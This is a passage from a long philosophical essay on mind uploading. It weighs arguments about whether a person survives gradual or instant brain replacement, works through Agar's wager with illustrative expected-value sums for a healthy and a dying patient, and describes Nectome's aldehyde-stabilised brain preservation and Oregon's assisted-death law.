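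Jaeger calls this mistake the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Researchers need a simplified model of the brain to study it, but they then mistake the model for the brain itself. On this view, an upload is such a model. Jaeger puts the probability that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero".

Functionalists can concede part of this. Chalmers says he is assuming that functional duplicates are possible, and that there will be none if neurons work in a way no computer can reproduce. Mogensen notes that even if organisation is all that matters for consciousness, the laws of nature might allow only neurons and their supporting cells to have the right organisation. So the fading argument could be sound without applying to any machine that engineers could build. The fly model that Eon used has the same firing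 threshold for every neuron, and a person whose neurons were replaced with devices like that would soon notice a change or lose the ability to notice one.

But Jaeger needs more than the claim that no device can match everything a neuron might ever do. The behaviour of Dave's own neurons changes from day to day, and he survives fevers, anaesthetics and the death of many of them. A replacement may only have to match the original neuron about as closely as that neuron matches itself from week to week, and Jaeger has not shown that no device could do this. He relies partly on a result by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that no simulation captures all of an organism's possible behaviour, which he admits has caused a good deal of controversy.

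Jaeger also argues that a living brain cannot be shut down for repairs. Surgeons would have to replace its parts while it was running, and he thinks any interruption would be lethal. Stopping the whole brain at normal body temperature is lethal, but people do not die each time a neuron stops. His remark about the map and the territory is also less convincing for a physical device in Dave's skull that passes current to cells and helps to move his arm. The remark is more convincing once the last neuron has gone and everything happens in software.

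### Speeding up the operation

Even if the functionalists are right and the silicon-brained man is conscious, he might be someone new. Chalmers argues that he is still Dave, the original person, by imagining that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. The man after one month is Dave₁, the man after two months is Dave₂, and so on. Dave₁ is surely Dave. If each man in the series is the same person as the one before, then Dave₁₀₀ is Dave as well. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which month's replacement kills Dave, or which neuron's if the surgeons replace one neuron at a time. Neurons also die naturally, so if losing a single neuron could end a person's existence, this might already have happened to any of us without anyone noticing.

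One can also say that identity comes in degrees, so the operation kills Dave little by little. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. The comparison is inexact, because a neuron survives the replacement of its molecules, whereas the surgeons remove the whole cell. In a book excerpt in Nautilus, Schneider quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wants to be uploaded, as saying that neurons last a long time even though their molecules change within a month. Someone on the biological view could consistently accept the replacement of molecules and object to the replacement of neurons.

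If Dave does survive a 100-month operation, it is hard to see why he should not survive one that takes a few hours. Chalmers imagines him awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt his consciousness, so there is a single stream of it from beginning to end, and Chalmers thinks this is an extremely strong reason for saying that one person has lived through the whole thing. The surgeons can then work faster and finish in minutes, and then in seconds. The limit is an operation that replaces the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading. This gives Chalmers an argument for optimism:

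1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

The gradual-replacement argument has the same structure as the pessimistic argument from the branch line. Each starts with a case where most people feel sure whether the person survives, adds that destructive uploading doesn't differ from that case in any important way, and concludes that the same answer applies. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should reject the second premise of the gradual-replacement argument and say that the intermediate brains are essential because they carry the person from each stage to the next. An instant upload has no intermediate brains. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but only inclined to think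 they would survive instant uploading, so he evidently isn't certain of the second premise either.

### Wiley and Koene's chain

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, defend that premise and extend it. Both are advocates in this field. Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and Koene founded Carboncopies, which promotes whole brain emulation. They argue against someone who accepts that both methods work perfectly but says that only gradual replacement preserves the person. To keep the comparison fair, they stipulate that both methods produce the same brain-shaped network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom. They then compare both with a third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which a device next to each neuron learns its behaviour, and then someone throws a master switch and all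 the devices take over at once.

Wiley and Koene compare scan-and-copy with instantaneous replacement by how far each moves the brain's functions. Instantaneous replacement moves each function 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre, from the neuron to its device, while scan-and-copy might move it across a room. If Dave survives the short move but not the long one, either there is a sharp limit, and a tiny increase in distance kills him, or his survival is a matter of degree. In the second case, two identical brains built at different distances from the old one could be 80 per cent and 30 per cent Dave. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd, and it is hard to disagree. They add that the tiny moves in a gradual replacement come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres in total, but this is a much weaker argument. If everyone in a large city took one step to the left, the steps would also add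 up to hundreds of kilometres, but the city would hardly have moved.

The other comparison is between instantaneous and slow replacement. Chalmers's 100-month operation would replace over 300 neurons a second. Wiley and Koene calculate that 100 days would require 10,000 a second, and a single day a million, so even the "gradual" procedures are fast. They ask at what rate Dave would start to die, and face the same unattractive choice between a sharp limit and a blend. Since the rate would leave no trace in the finished brain, nobody could detect its effect on identity. They conclude that we should not believe in such an effect without a reason.

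Someone might object that the same reasoning "proves" that one grain of sand is a heap, since you can remove grains from a heap one at a time and never find the grain that matters. Wiley and Koene answer that we already know a heap differs from a grain, while the difference between slow replacement and scanning is exactly what is in dispute. That is a good reply to someone with no other reason to think that scanning kills, but an opponent convinced by the branch line has another reason.

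Their argument that the products are identical is also weaker than they suggest. A perfect forgery may match a painting atom for atom and still not be the painting, because the artist never touched it. Chalmers's twin likewise matches him but is someone else. If history matters in these cases, it may matter for brains too, and slow and instant procedures have different histories. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* develops this reply using immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. In gradual replacement, each new device joins a brain that is already running and is still almost entirely what it was a moment before. In an instant procedure, no working part of the old brain remains for the new parts to join. This difference gives a reason why speed matters, though the point at which a procedure becomes too fast may be vague, just as it is vague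 how quickly builders can renew a house before it becomes a new house.

Wiley and Koene compare a person to a book, which is the same book in every printed copy, so they could reply that they are not talking about objects. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing of that kind, but considers this a serious drawback. There could then be as many instances of Dave as there are copies of a bestseller, and the leading theories of personal identity all assume that a mind is a particular thing with a particular history. Burning one copy of a novel does not destroy the novel, but the owner of that copy still loses something, and BioDave might likewise feel that his own death is a loss.

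Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) shows how a replacement that looks smooth from outside could destroy a separate mind. Everyone in the story has a small computer, called the jewel, in their head. It receives the same inputs as the brain and learns to produce the same outputs. In early adulthood, surgeons connect the jewel to the body and destroy the brain, and people who have had the operation say it was easy. The narrator puts it off for years. Shortly before his operation, the link that keeps the jewel synchronised with the brain fails. He cannot move his body, and realises that he is the jewel and that the brain is someone else. He keeps quiet and lets the surgeons destroy the brain. Wiley and Koene's devices only monitor the brain until the switch, but devices that ran while they were learning would also put two minds in one head, with no outward sign of it.

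### If both procedures are fatal

Wiley and Koene admit that their argument shows only that a person survives both procedures or neither. They urge us to conclude that the person survives both. But someone who is sure that scanning kills the person can use the same argument to conclude that slow replacement does too.

Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about whether a person would survive either procedure. They regard a person as a concrete thing that lasts through time, and they argue that no such thing could survive the gaps that uploading involves. In their example, which appears in the volume by Clowes and colleagues, a machine scans Fernando's brain in Siena and a computer in Washington runs the result. If this were still Fernando, he would have gone from Siena to Washington without being anywhere in between, since only a description of his brain, and not Fernando himself, crossed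 the Atlantic. Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample, since it moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century without travelling along the road. Corabi and Schneider reply that a university exists by convention, so people can decide what counts as its moving, but they can't decide by convention whether Fernando is alive.

A destructive scan involves gaps in time, material and place. IEET's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* describes the view that once the brain's activity stops, the original person is gone, even if it later restarts with every memory in place. Surgery gives us some evidence against this. For certain operations, doctors cool a patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, and nobody doubts that the same person wakes up. So a gap in time does not seem to be fatal if the brain tissue stays where it is. Replacing the molecules in that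 tissue slowly enough does not seem to be fatal either. But we have no ordinary example of a person jumping from one place to another, and ordinary life gives us little guidance about all three gaps together.

It is less clear that Corabi and Schneider's argument works against gradual replacement. They say that each stage has its own dramatic moment, when a computer processes the information from the part it has replaced and takes over that part's work. But if the devices stay in Dave's skull, Dave as a whole follows an unbroken path through space and never stops working. Only one small function at a time jumps from tissue to a device, much as when a patient gets an artificial heart valve. Schneider argues more cautiously that we do not know how much change a person can survive, so even a single brain implant could be too much. This is a reason to hesitate, but it falls well short of showing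 that the patient dies.

The argument that slow replacement kills is stronger when it starts from duplication. In Thomas Hobbes's version of the Ship of Theseus, which Jaeger retells, someone collects the rotten planks, restores them, and builds a second ship to the old design. In the equivalent case for Dave, the surgeons keep every neuron they remove alive in a dish and, after 100 months, put them back together in a new body. The man who wakes up has all of Dave's original brain, and his last memories date from around the time of the operation. The silicon-brained man has been living with Dave's family all along. Both have a claim to be Dave, and many people who had no doubts about the silicon-brained man would hesitate once they heard about the dish. But what happens in the dish makes no difference to him. So if he is not Dave when the surgeons keep the neurons, the branch-line reasoning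 implies that he is not Dave when they throw them away.

Gradual replacement is open to the same objection as the scanner, and people who feel safe with it may only be failing to imagine the second brain. It still seems more likely to preserve the person. If only psychological continuity matters, both procedures preserve it. If a person must also have an unbroken physical history, only gradual replacement might provide one. On the biological view, the scanner certainly kills, but an animal might survive with an artificial upper brain much as it would with an artificial heart, at least while the rest of its body was alive. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest form and says he would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological body, though he expects he may never get the option. The methods researchers are now developing start with examining a dead brain under a microscope,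 and nobody has a device that could replace even one of Dave's neurons in all the ways Jaeger describes.

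## The same offer made to a healthy person and to a dying one

Suppose a clinic offers to scan two people tomorrow and run each of them as an upload. Anna is forty and healthy, and can expect to live about forty more years. Ben has a disease that will kill him in six months. The arguments about survival apply equally to both, and neither can be sure of waking up. But Anna would be risking forty years and Ben only six months, so the same offer might be foolish for her and sensible for him. The kind of life they would wake up to also matters.

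### Would an upload's life be a good one?

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it can buy. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts theories of well-being into three families, a division it traces to Parfit. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

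Hedonists have the most to like about uploading. An upload can't get heart disease, and it could go on having good days for as long as somebody kept it running. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, raises the possibility of engineering digital minds without emotional adaptation, the tendency to get used to good fortune. But if Anna never got used to anything, she would have a different character from the woman who signed the form. Asked about minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, some experts doubted that welfare would grow in step with computing power, and others doubted that the figure was meaningful.

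The loss of the body is harder to judge. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how hormones and other chemicals constantly affect the brain and what a person feels, and how motor skills and reflexes fit the length and weight of a person's limbs. An upload cut off from all this might feel ill, or its brain activity might become unstable. Others argue that a simulated body only has to provide a working loop of sensation and movement, and that the emulation could adapt to the rest. A hedonist would be satisfied with any simulated body that felt right. But if Anna wants to hold her children, feeling as if she is holding them does not give her what she wants. The loss may matter less to Ben, whose body now mostly gives him pain.

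Companionship raises a similar problem. An upload could talk to its family through a screen, or the operator could surround it with simulated friends. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers an emulation that seems to live among other people, and notes that one might see no value in a life deceived in this way. For a hedonist, simulated friends are as good as real ones if the upload never finds out. On the other two theories, the upload may be missing something important even if it is perfectly content.

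Whoever runs the hardware also decides where the upload can go. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an emulation with the knowledge and beliefs of an ordinary person. She would prefer to leave the research centre and virtual environments of a company called OpenMind, but its security measures stop her. The paper concludes that this confinement wrongs her just as prison wrongs an innocent human. A hedonist can object only to Emma's unhappiness, and would have no complaint if OpenMind altered her until she liked the place. Desire theorists also have trouble objecting to that alteration, because the altered Emma would be getting what she wanted. An objective list theory that includes freedom better explains why altering her would be wrong.

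Most people think none of this matters if the upload is not conscious. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out in *Prudential Longtermism* that on hedonism an unconscious simulation has no well-being at all. It is less clear what the other theories imply, since a machine with no experiences might still finish a novel or achieve its aims. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel discusses the strong intuition that such a creature's life is never good or bad for it. He finds considerable drawbacks in five ways of explaining the intuition, and also in rejecting it. Anna and Ben can probably rely on the intuition, because neither of them hopes to be replaced by something that feels nothing.

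### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that Anna should refuse even if she is fairly confident that she would wake up. He models his argument on Pascal's wager. Pascal thought that people lose little by believing in God and might gain an eternity in paradise, so they should try to believe even if they think God is very unlikely to exist.

Agar's bet, which he calls Searle's wager, is about whether a computer can be conscious. Kurzweil says it can and Searle says it cannot. If Anna refuses to upload, she lives whichever of them is right, and she can still have any enhancement that leaves her biological brain intact. If she uploads and Kurzweil is right, she gets a longer life, free of disease, and a far greater intellect. If she uploads and Searle is right, she dies and an unconscious machine takes her place.

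He does not claim that Searle is probably right. He imagines someone who is 80 per cent confident that computers can think, which is enough to defend the view vigorously in a debate. But he thinks a 20 per cent doubt, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational, because Anna has a great deal to lose and less to gain than she might suppose.

Anna has a great deal to lose because medicine will have improved by the time anyone can upload. Agar borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. De Grey thinks people who reach it could live for a thousand years. Agar takes no position on de Grey's dates, but expects escape velocity to come before uploading, which would require a complete neuroscience and a way of turning everything relevant in the brain into computation. In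 that case, Anna would lose centuries of life if the scan killed her. Better medicine would also give her much of what she wanted from the upload, such as a long life without disease.

Agar explains why the gain is small by comparing two lottery tickets. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million are both worth $100,000 on average. Most of us would choose the first, because a million dollars already pays for much of what we want. Similarly, a healthy woman with a few implants might live for centuries and learn languages easily, and she has few desires that only a vastly greater mind could satisfy. If she became such a mind, she might also stop wanting what she wants now. Agar suspects that most parents find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them.

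He even doubts the value of speed, one of the benefits Kurzweil promises. We are not aware of the fastest things our brains do, such as working out where a tennis ball is going, so thinking a million times faster might leave no time for consciousness. It would also be bad for family life, since Anna would wait what felt like more than eleven days for each second of her daughter's reply. Running the upload at human speed would avoid both problems but give up one of the main reasons for uploading.

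Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that the principle "avoid anything that might kill you" is useless, because too many of our actions might kill us. He also thinks that uploading is less likely to kill a person than Agar supposes. Agar does say at one point that the wager requires only some possibility that computers cannot think, but he later accepts that the size of the risk matters, because no outcome of this bet is infinitely good, unlike paradise in Pascal's wager.

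Agar answered Levy in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a blog post about the exchange, he tried to show that the risk is large by arguing that when informed people disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He then imagined an omniscient being who offers a bet on your philosophical beliefs. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism is true, but would not bet his life on it. The post objects that this only restates the original wager. The imaginary bet is also much easier to refuse than the clinic's offer, because it pays only a little money, while the clinic is offering a much longer life.

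Levy also thought that uploading might look far more attractive to people who had already enjoyed centuries of biological enhancement, much as a million dollars looks trivial to a billionaire. A man of fifty might learn bridge because he expects to like it when he retires, though it bores him now. Agar replies that the man can foresee a recognisably human retirement, whereas an upload might have alien values or little individuality left. That is a good objection to Kurzweil's plans to fill the universe with intelligence, but Anna might only want to go on much as she is.

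The prediction about medicine is the weakest part of Agar's argument. As the blog post points out, someone who has to decide will already know whether life-extending treatments exist. If none exist, it doesn't help her that people once expected them to arrive first. At most, she could choose a treatment that adds a few years to her life and hope for better ones.

Agar also says that survival and death are the only two possibilities, but his 20 per cent chance of death covers only the case in which the upload isn't conscious. Anna would also die if the upload were conscious but someone else. If she is 80 per cent sure that it would be conscious, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of survival is 40 per cent. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, would put it lower, because he doubts that copying someone's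 mental states could move that person into a computer, whatever kind of thing a person is.

### Anna's sum and Ben's

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Let p be the chance that the upload is a conscious continuation of the person who enters the scanner. That person gets 1,000 good years if it is and none if it isn't. Anna has 40 good years left if she doesn't upload, so uploading gives her more expected years if 1,000p is greater than 40, or p is above 0.04. Ben has only half a year left, so for him p must be above 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

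Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, comes to a similar conclusion about a dying patient who is offered a future on a cloud server for a small fee. Gäb thinks we have no idea whether the patient would still exist afterwards, but that the patient should probably accept anyway, since there is nothing to lose.

If Anna must decide tomorrow, the sum also seems to favour accepting, because Agar's 80 per cent and even 40 per cent are far above 0.04. Suppose instead that she can live out her forty years first, with a 0.9 chance that the offer is still open at the end. The other 0.1 covers the clinic's closing, a sudden death, or a dementia that destroys what the scanner would have recorded. Waiting then gives her an expected 40 + 900p years. Uploading now gives her 1,000p, which is more if p is above 0.4 and the same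 if p is exactly 0.4.

Better medicine makes waiting more attractive. Ignoring wars and other catastrophes, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that life expectancy would be about 770 years if ageing stopped and people kept dying at 0.13 per cent a year, the rate for Americans aged thirty or thirty-one. With 770 years to lose, Anna should upload tomorrow only if p is above 0.77, even if she will never get another chance. If she can wait, and her p is 0.8, uploading now is worth 800 years, and waiting is worth 770 plus 800 times the chance that the offer lasts. So waiting is better if that chance is above about 4 per cent. If she had only forty years left, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. This supports Agar's claim about medicine without relying on his claim that a 20 per cent risk is always too much.

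While she waits, Anna could find out how operators treat their uploads. She would learn less about whether people survive uploading, since every upload would claim to have survived. But Kent thinks that science might one day reveal a new fact about personal identity, as it did about fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, it would have been reasonable to think that in some societies a child's father was simply the man who took on the role and whom the mother accepted. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Ben will die long before any such discovery about identity, so he can't wait for it unless having his brain preserved counts as waiting.

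### The risk of captivity

Gäb's claim that the patient has nothing to lose depends on the upload's life being a good one. A contributor to *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper of the same name, passes on the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel like aeons. The captor does not have to be a sadist, since OpenMind only wanted to keep Emma where she was. An upload also cannot count on death to end its captivity, as it eventually would for a human prisoner, because the operator controls the off switch.

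Suppose that surviving the scan would give Anna a 95 per cent chance of 1,000 good years and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 captive ones. If each captive year is as bad as k good years are good, surviving is worth 950 − 50k good years, which is 450 when k is 10 and −50 when k is 20. The table shows how high p has to be for uploading to be the better choice, assuming that waiting would not change the risk of captivity.

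| | Anna, deciding tomorrow | Anna, if she can wait | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of captivity | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| 5% risk, k = 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| 5% risk, k = 20 | never | never | never |

Once k is above 19, even Ben should refuse, and being more confident of survival makes the offer worse. Besides the half year he gives up, uploading loses him the equivalent of half a good year at a p of 0.01 and forty-five good years at a p of 0.9. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying, makes the related point that having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart may be a more worrying prospect if you believe the emulation would be you.

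A reader could fairly object that the 5 per cent figure is invented and that cruelty is rarely profitable. Running an upload costs money, and most operators would presumably rather serve customers than abuse them. It is also hard to say whether a year of torture is twenty times as bad as a good year is good, although some people would not accept a year of torture for any number of pleasant years. Ben could reasonably ask for a switch that lets him end his own program, but he would be relying on the clinic, and everyone who might own it over the next thousand years, to leave the switch alone.

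### Very long lives and very small chances

The 1,000-year figure is arbitrary. If an upload could run for a million years, Anna should accept at any p above one in 25,000, and Ben at any p above one in two million. Both would have to step into the scanner even if almost everyone thought it was fatal. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this sort of reasoning. They argue that a small chance of anti-ageing treatments and uploading could make the far future dominate some living people's expected well-being.

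Levy objected that Agar's principle would forbid almost everything, because almost everything carries a small risk of death. A principle of pursuing any small chance of an enormously long life is no easier to follow, because there would always be a less plausible offer of an even longer life. Ignoring chances below some limit would avoid this, but any particular limit looks arbitrary.

Part of the difficulty disappears when the calculation includes everything that can go wrong in a million years. A 5 per cent risk of captivity over 1,000 years is about one in 20,000 each year. If that yearly risk stays the same, captivity at some point in a million years is almost certain. Anna can't assume the extra years would be good without considering who will be running the computer.

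Some philosophers also doubt that later years are worth as much as earlier ones. Larry Temkin has suggested that an extremely long life might become boring, and gives the example of his favourite rock music, which he has played so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that he could try new music.

Gustafsson and Kosonen take another reason more seriously. Over thousands of years, an upload might delete its memories of being Anna to make room for more useful ones. All the later years still count for her if what matters in survival is continuity, but if it is connectedness, years with no direct links to her present life give her nothing. According to Gustafsson and Kosonen, Parfit and David Lewis both wavered between the two views.

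Discounting future years makes a large difference to the sum. Suppose Anna's stake in a future year halves for every fifty years between then and now. A thousand upload years are then worth about 72 ordinary years to her, and so are a million. Her forty biological years are worth about 31, so she should upload tomorrow only if p is above 0.43. Ben's limit is still below 0.01. Discounting this way stops the sum from favouring an upload at absurdly small chances, but keeps the difference between the two patients.

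### Can a replica's happiness make up for a death?

If the upload is conscious but is not Anna, the sum counts its value as zero, although someone may be enjoying 1,000 good years. A clinic could point out that the world gains those years whoever lives them. That might be a reason for Anna to sacrifice herself, but it does not compensate her, just as the health of the people who receive a donor's kidneys does not compensate the donor for dying. On some desire theories, however, if Ben wants someone to finish his book and look after his children, it would be good for him if his replica did both, even though he was dead.

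Kent asks a different question about replicas, which is how much value identical copies of a life add. He imagines Alice, Bob and some other twenty-one-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. The researchers can emulate each of them once, or they can emulate Alice many times in sealed computers with identical inputs, so that every run is the same life. Kent calls the view that the extra runs add nothing "replication futility", and the view that they add less than the lives of different people "replication inferiority". He finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He adds that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would feel at best muted gratitude on hearing that the same year would also run in identical copies.

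Kent assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious and keep the original's identity, so he does not show that a replica's life can compensate anyone. But his argument suggests that Anna could not turn 1,000 years into 25,000 by ordering twenty-five identical runs. Small differences between the runs, such as a briefly altered shade of red, would not help much either. How this applies to suffering is less clear. If extra identical runs add no value, torturing a million identical copies of someone seems no worse than torturing one, and few people would be happy to accept that.

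Kent finds Parfit surprisingly unclear about copies that go on to lead different lives. Parfit writes that "Two does not equal zero," and Kent asks whether two equals one. Parfit never explains why dividing is only about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years lived.

Someone who accepts Parfit's view will have a more basic objection to Anna's calculation. If the question of whether she wakes up is empty, there is no hidden fact whose probability p could measure. The LessWrong discussion includes the same complaint, that asking how likely you are to "really go on" is fundamentally confused. But Anna can still be unsure whether the upload would be conscious and the copy accurate, so she should keep those doubts in p and drop the doubt about identity. If she was 80 per cent sure about consciousness and gave even odds on identity, her p would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8,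 which would make uploading tomorrow better than waiting if the risk of captivity is small. If she gives Parfit only an even chance of being right, her p is about 0.6.

Gäb agrees with Parfit that personal identity is not what matters, but unlike Parfit, he cares about whether any future experiences will have what he calls "mineness", the quality that makes an experience his. He thinks this question has a definite answer and that we have no theory to predict it. So p is meaningful to him, but he cannot put a number on it. If captivity is unlikely enough, Ben can accept the offer without an exact value for p, but Anna cannot.

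If Parfit's extreme claim is true, Anna has no special reason to care about her own future, so she cannot decide what to do by working out what is best for her. She could still care about good years no matter whose they are, and then the upload's 1,000 years would count in full as long as it was conscious, whether or not it was her. But she would also have to count the years that the clinic's fee could add to strangers' lives, and what it would be like for her children to lose their mother.

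## Preserving a brain at death so that it can be scanned later

No clinic can upload Ben today, and he has six months to live. He can buy a promise to preserve his brain when he dies, so that someone may scan it if the technology is ever developed. Nectome, a startup in the Portland, Oregon area, sells this service to people with terminal illnesses. The service is the closest real case to destructive uploading, because the customer gives up every known way of having their own brain revived.

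### What the chemicals do

Nectome's method is called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. It combines the way neuroscientists prepare tissue for electron microscopes with the antifreeze that companies use in cryonics, the storage of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) describes the main steps:

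1. Soon after the heart stops, a surgeon inserts a tube into the patient's circulation and flushes out the blood.
2. Pumps send an aldehyde, a chemical related to formaldehyde, through the vessels. It bonds proteins to one another, which stops the cells' chemistry and holds their structure in place.
3. Cryoprotectants then replace the water, which would otherwise form ice crystals and tear the tissue.
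4. Technicians cool the body to about −32°C for storage.

The aldehyde goes in first because cryoprotectants draw water out of cells, which in ordinary cryonics crushes the neurons, according to Song (2026) in *Less Dead*. Song, who founded Nectome, says that her method keeps every synapse and almost every protein, lipid and nucleic acid in the body. If she is right, a future scanner might recover some of what a wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, compared the available methods and found this to be the only one with good evidence that it can keep a mammal's connectome intact for a century. But nobody has yet decoded a person's memories from preserved tissue, and Nectome's post *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough* concedes that people in the field disagree about how much structure is enough.

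The Brain Preservation Foundation announced a prize for the method in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, which calls the result "a very, very dead brain" and says biological revival is impossible. Nectome says it is agnostic about how revival might happen. Some specialists who took part in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* hope for machines that could rebuild tissue molecule by molecule, even after fixation. No such machines exist, and nobody knows how to undo the chemical bonds that fixation forms throughout a brain and restart it. Ben's main hope would be an upload. The Foundation's president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, has called the method "cryonics for uploaders".

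### The first fourteen minutes

The chemicals reach the brain through its blood vessels, which start to close within minutes of the heart stopping, as the cells lining them swell and clots form. Harms, in *Nectome*, estimates that after fifteen minutes most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off. Harms is an AI researcher who visited the company in March 2026 and bought two preservations, so he is well informed but has a stake in its success.

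Nectome's evidence comes from pigs. Surgeons have about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest to start flushing out the blood, according to the abstract of the company's March 2026 preprint, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces in *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. Hoodline reports that brains treated closer to 18 minutes showed clear damage. The company allows itself 12 minutes. No journal had reviewed the preprint when it appeared, and a commenter on *Less Dead* counted only five pigs in it and said the first two failed because of misplaced tubes. A limit based on so few healthy animals could easily be off by a few minutes for a dying human.

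Nectome expects tissue to last for thousands of years at −32°C, but it can only infer this from chemistry and short tests, such as keeping a preserved rat brain at 60°C for about twelve hours before examining it. The brains that won the Foundation's prizes were kept at a much lower temperature.

Starting the preservation before death would work even better. In the prize experiments, surgeons placed the tubes in animals that were unconscious but still breathing, so the brain had oxygen until the chemicals arrived. When a person dies slowly, their circulation may be failing for hours or days, and the brain deteriorates before anyone can declare death. Nectome therefore accepts only customers who plan their deaths with a doctor's help.

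### From a prize to a price list

Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation around 2010 and offered prizes to anyone who could preserve the synapses of a whole mammalian brain. He meant to challenge the cryonics companies, whose results did not impress him. Song, then a graduate student at MIT, volunteered for the Foundation and realised that a method using the fixatives neuroscientists already used might win. She joined the cryobiologist Greg Fahy at the company 21st Century Medicine, and they published the method in 2015. It won the small-mammal prize with a rabbit brain in February 2016 and the large-mammal prize, worth $80,000, with a pig brain in early 2018. The judges examined the pig brain under electron microscopes after rewarming it. But the Foundation said at the time that it did not support offering the method to patients, because one laboratory success is little evidence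 of quality control.

Song and Michael McCanna had meanwhile founded Nectome, and they presented it to investors in March 2018. The MIT Technology Review headline *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* remained associated with the company for years. The report quoted a Nectome founder as saying that the experience would be "identical to physician-assisted suicide". An article that Formosa Deportiva reposted describes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as the twenty-fifth person to join the waiting list, with a deposit of $10,000. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that by early April deposits had passed $200,000 and the MIT Media Lab had ended its contract with the company.

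Harms complains that the headline was unfair, because Nectome preserves people who are already dying and leaves any uploading to others. That describes the present service fairly, but the 2018 plan, according to the reposted article, was to pump the chemicals through living, anaesthetised patients, which would have killed them.

Song spent the following years making the method work after death. In 2021 she and two assistants needed twenty-two minutes to preserve a pig, and her team now needs about five. In March 2026 Nectome began selling preservations in advance. The list price was $250,000, early buyers could pay $100,000, and Harms was offered a price of $20,000 until the end of April. A customer would spend a few days with family in the Oregon foothills and die there. Fixed tissue stays stable for months at room temperature, so the family could hold an open-casket funeral before the body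 went into storage.

When Song answered questions that spring, Nectome had not preserved anyone and had no fund for looking after bodies. It plans to set aside enough money with each sale for a hundred years of storage. It also hoped to get accreditation from Hayworth's Foundation and to begin preserving people before the end of the year. The article that Formosa Deportiva copied in August still said the company did not provide the service.

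Two older organisations, Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, have each stored about 250 people over some fifty years. The Cryonics Institute charges between $28,000 and $45,000. Both will respond to an unplanned death, though often hours or days late. Alcor also handles planned deaths, and its *Monthly news & updates* (2020) reports its second case of a member who arranged an assisted death and helped to plan his own cryopreservation. Fahy has gone back to working without fixative. In a 2026 preprint, he and his colleagues report preserving the structure of whole rabbit brains with cryoprotectant alone. The treatment shrinks the tissue badly, but they say that adding water back reverses this. They also examined samples from a man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and had spent three hours in the cold before treatment. *Honey, I shrunk the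 brain* describes these conditions as realistic. Synapses were still visible in some of the samples.

### Who may die on schedule

Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to a competent adult whom they expect to die within six months. Patients must take the drugs themselves but need not live in the state. Ben would just about qualify, but Anna would not, because she is healthy. Nectome's staff could not start work on Ben until someone had declared him dead, and death can take hours after a patient swallows the drugs. In *What’s the distinction between a pre-mortem process and a Medical Aid In*, the company notes that the law makes no exception for preservation. Ben would also have to donate his body to research. Hoodline reports that some ethicists think a commercial preservation service fits poorly with the purpose of Oregon's law, which is about ending a terminal illness and does not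 mention brains.

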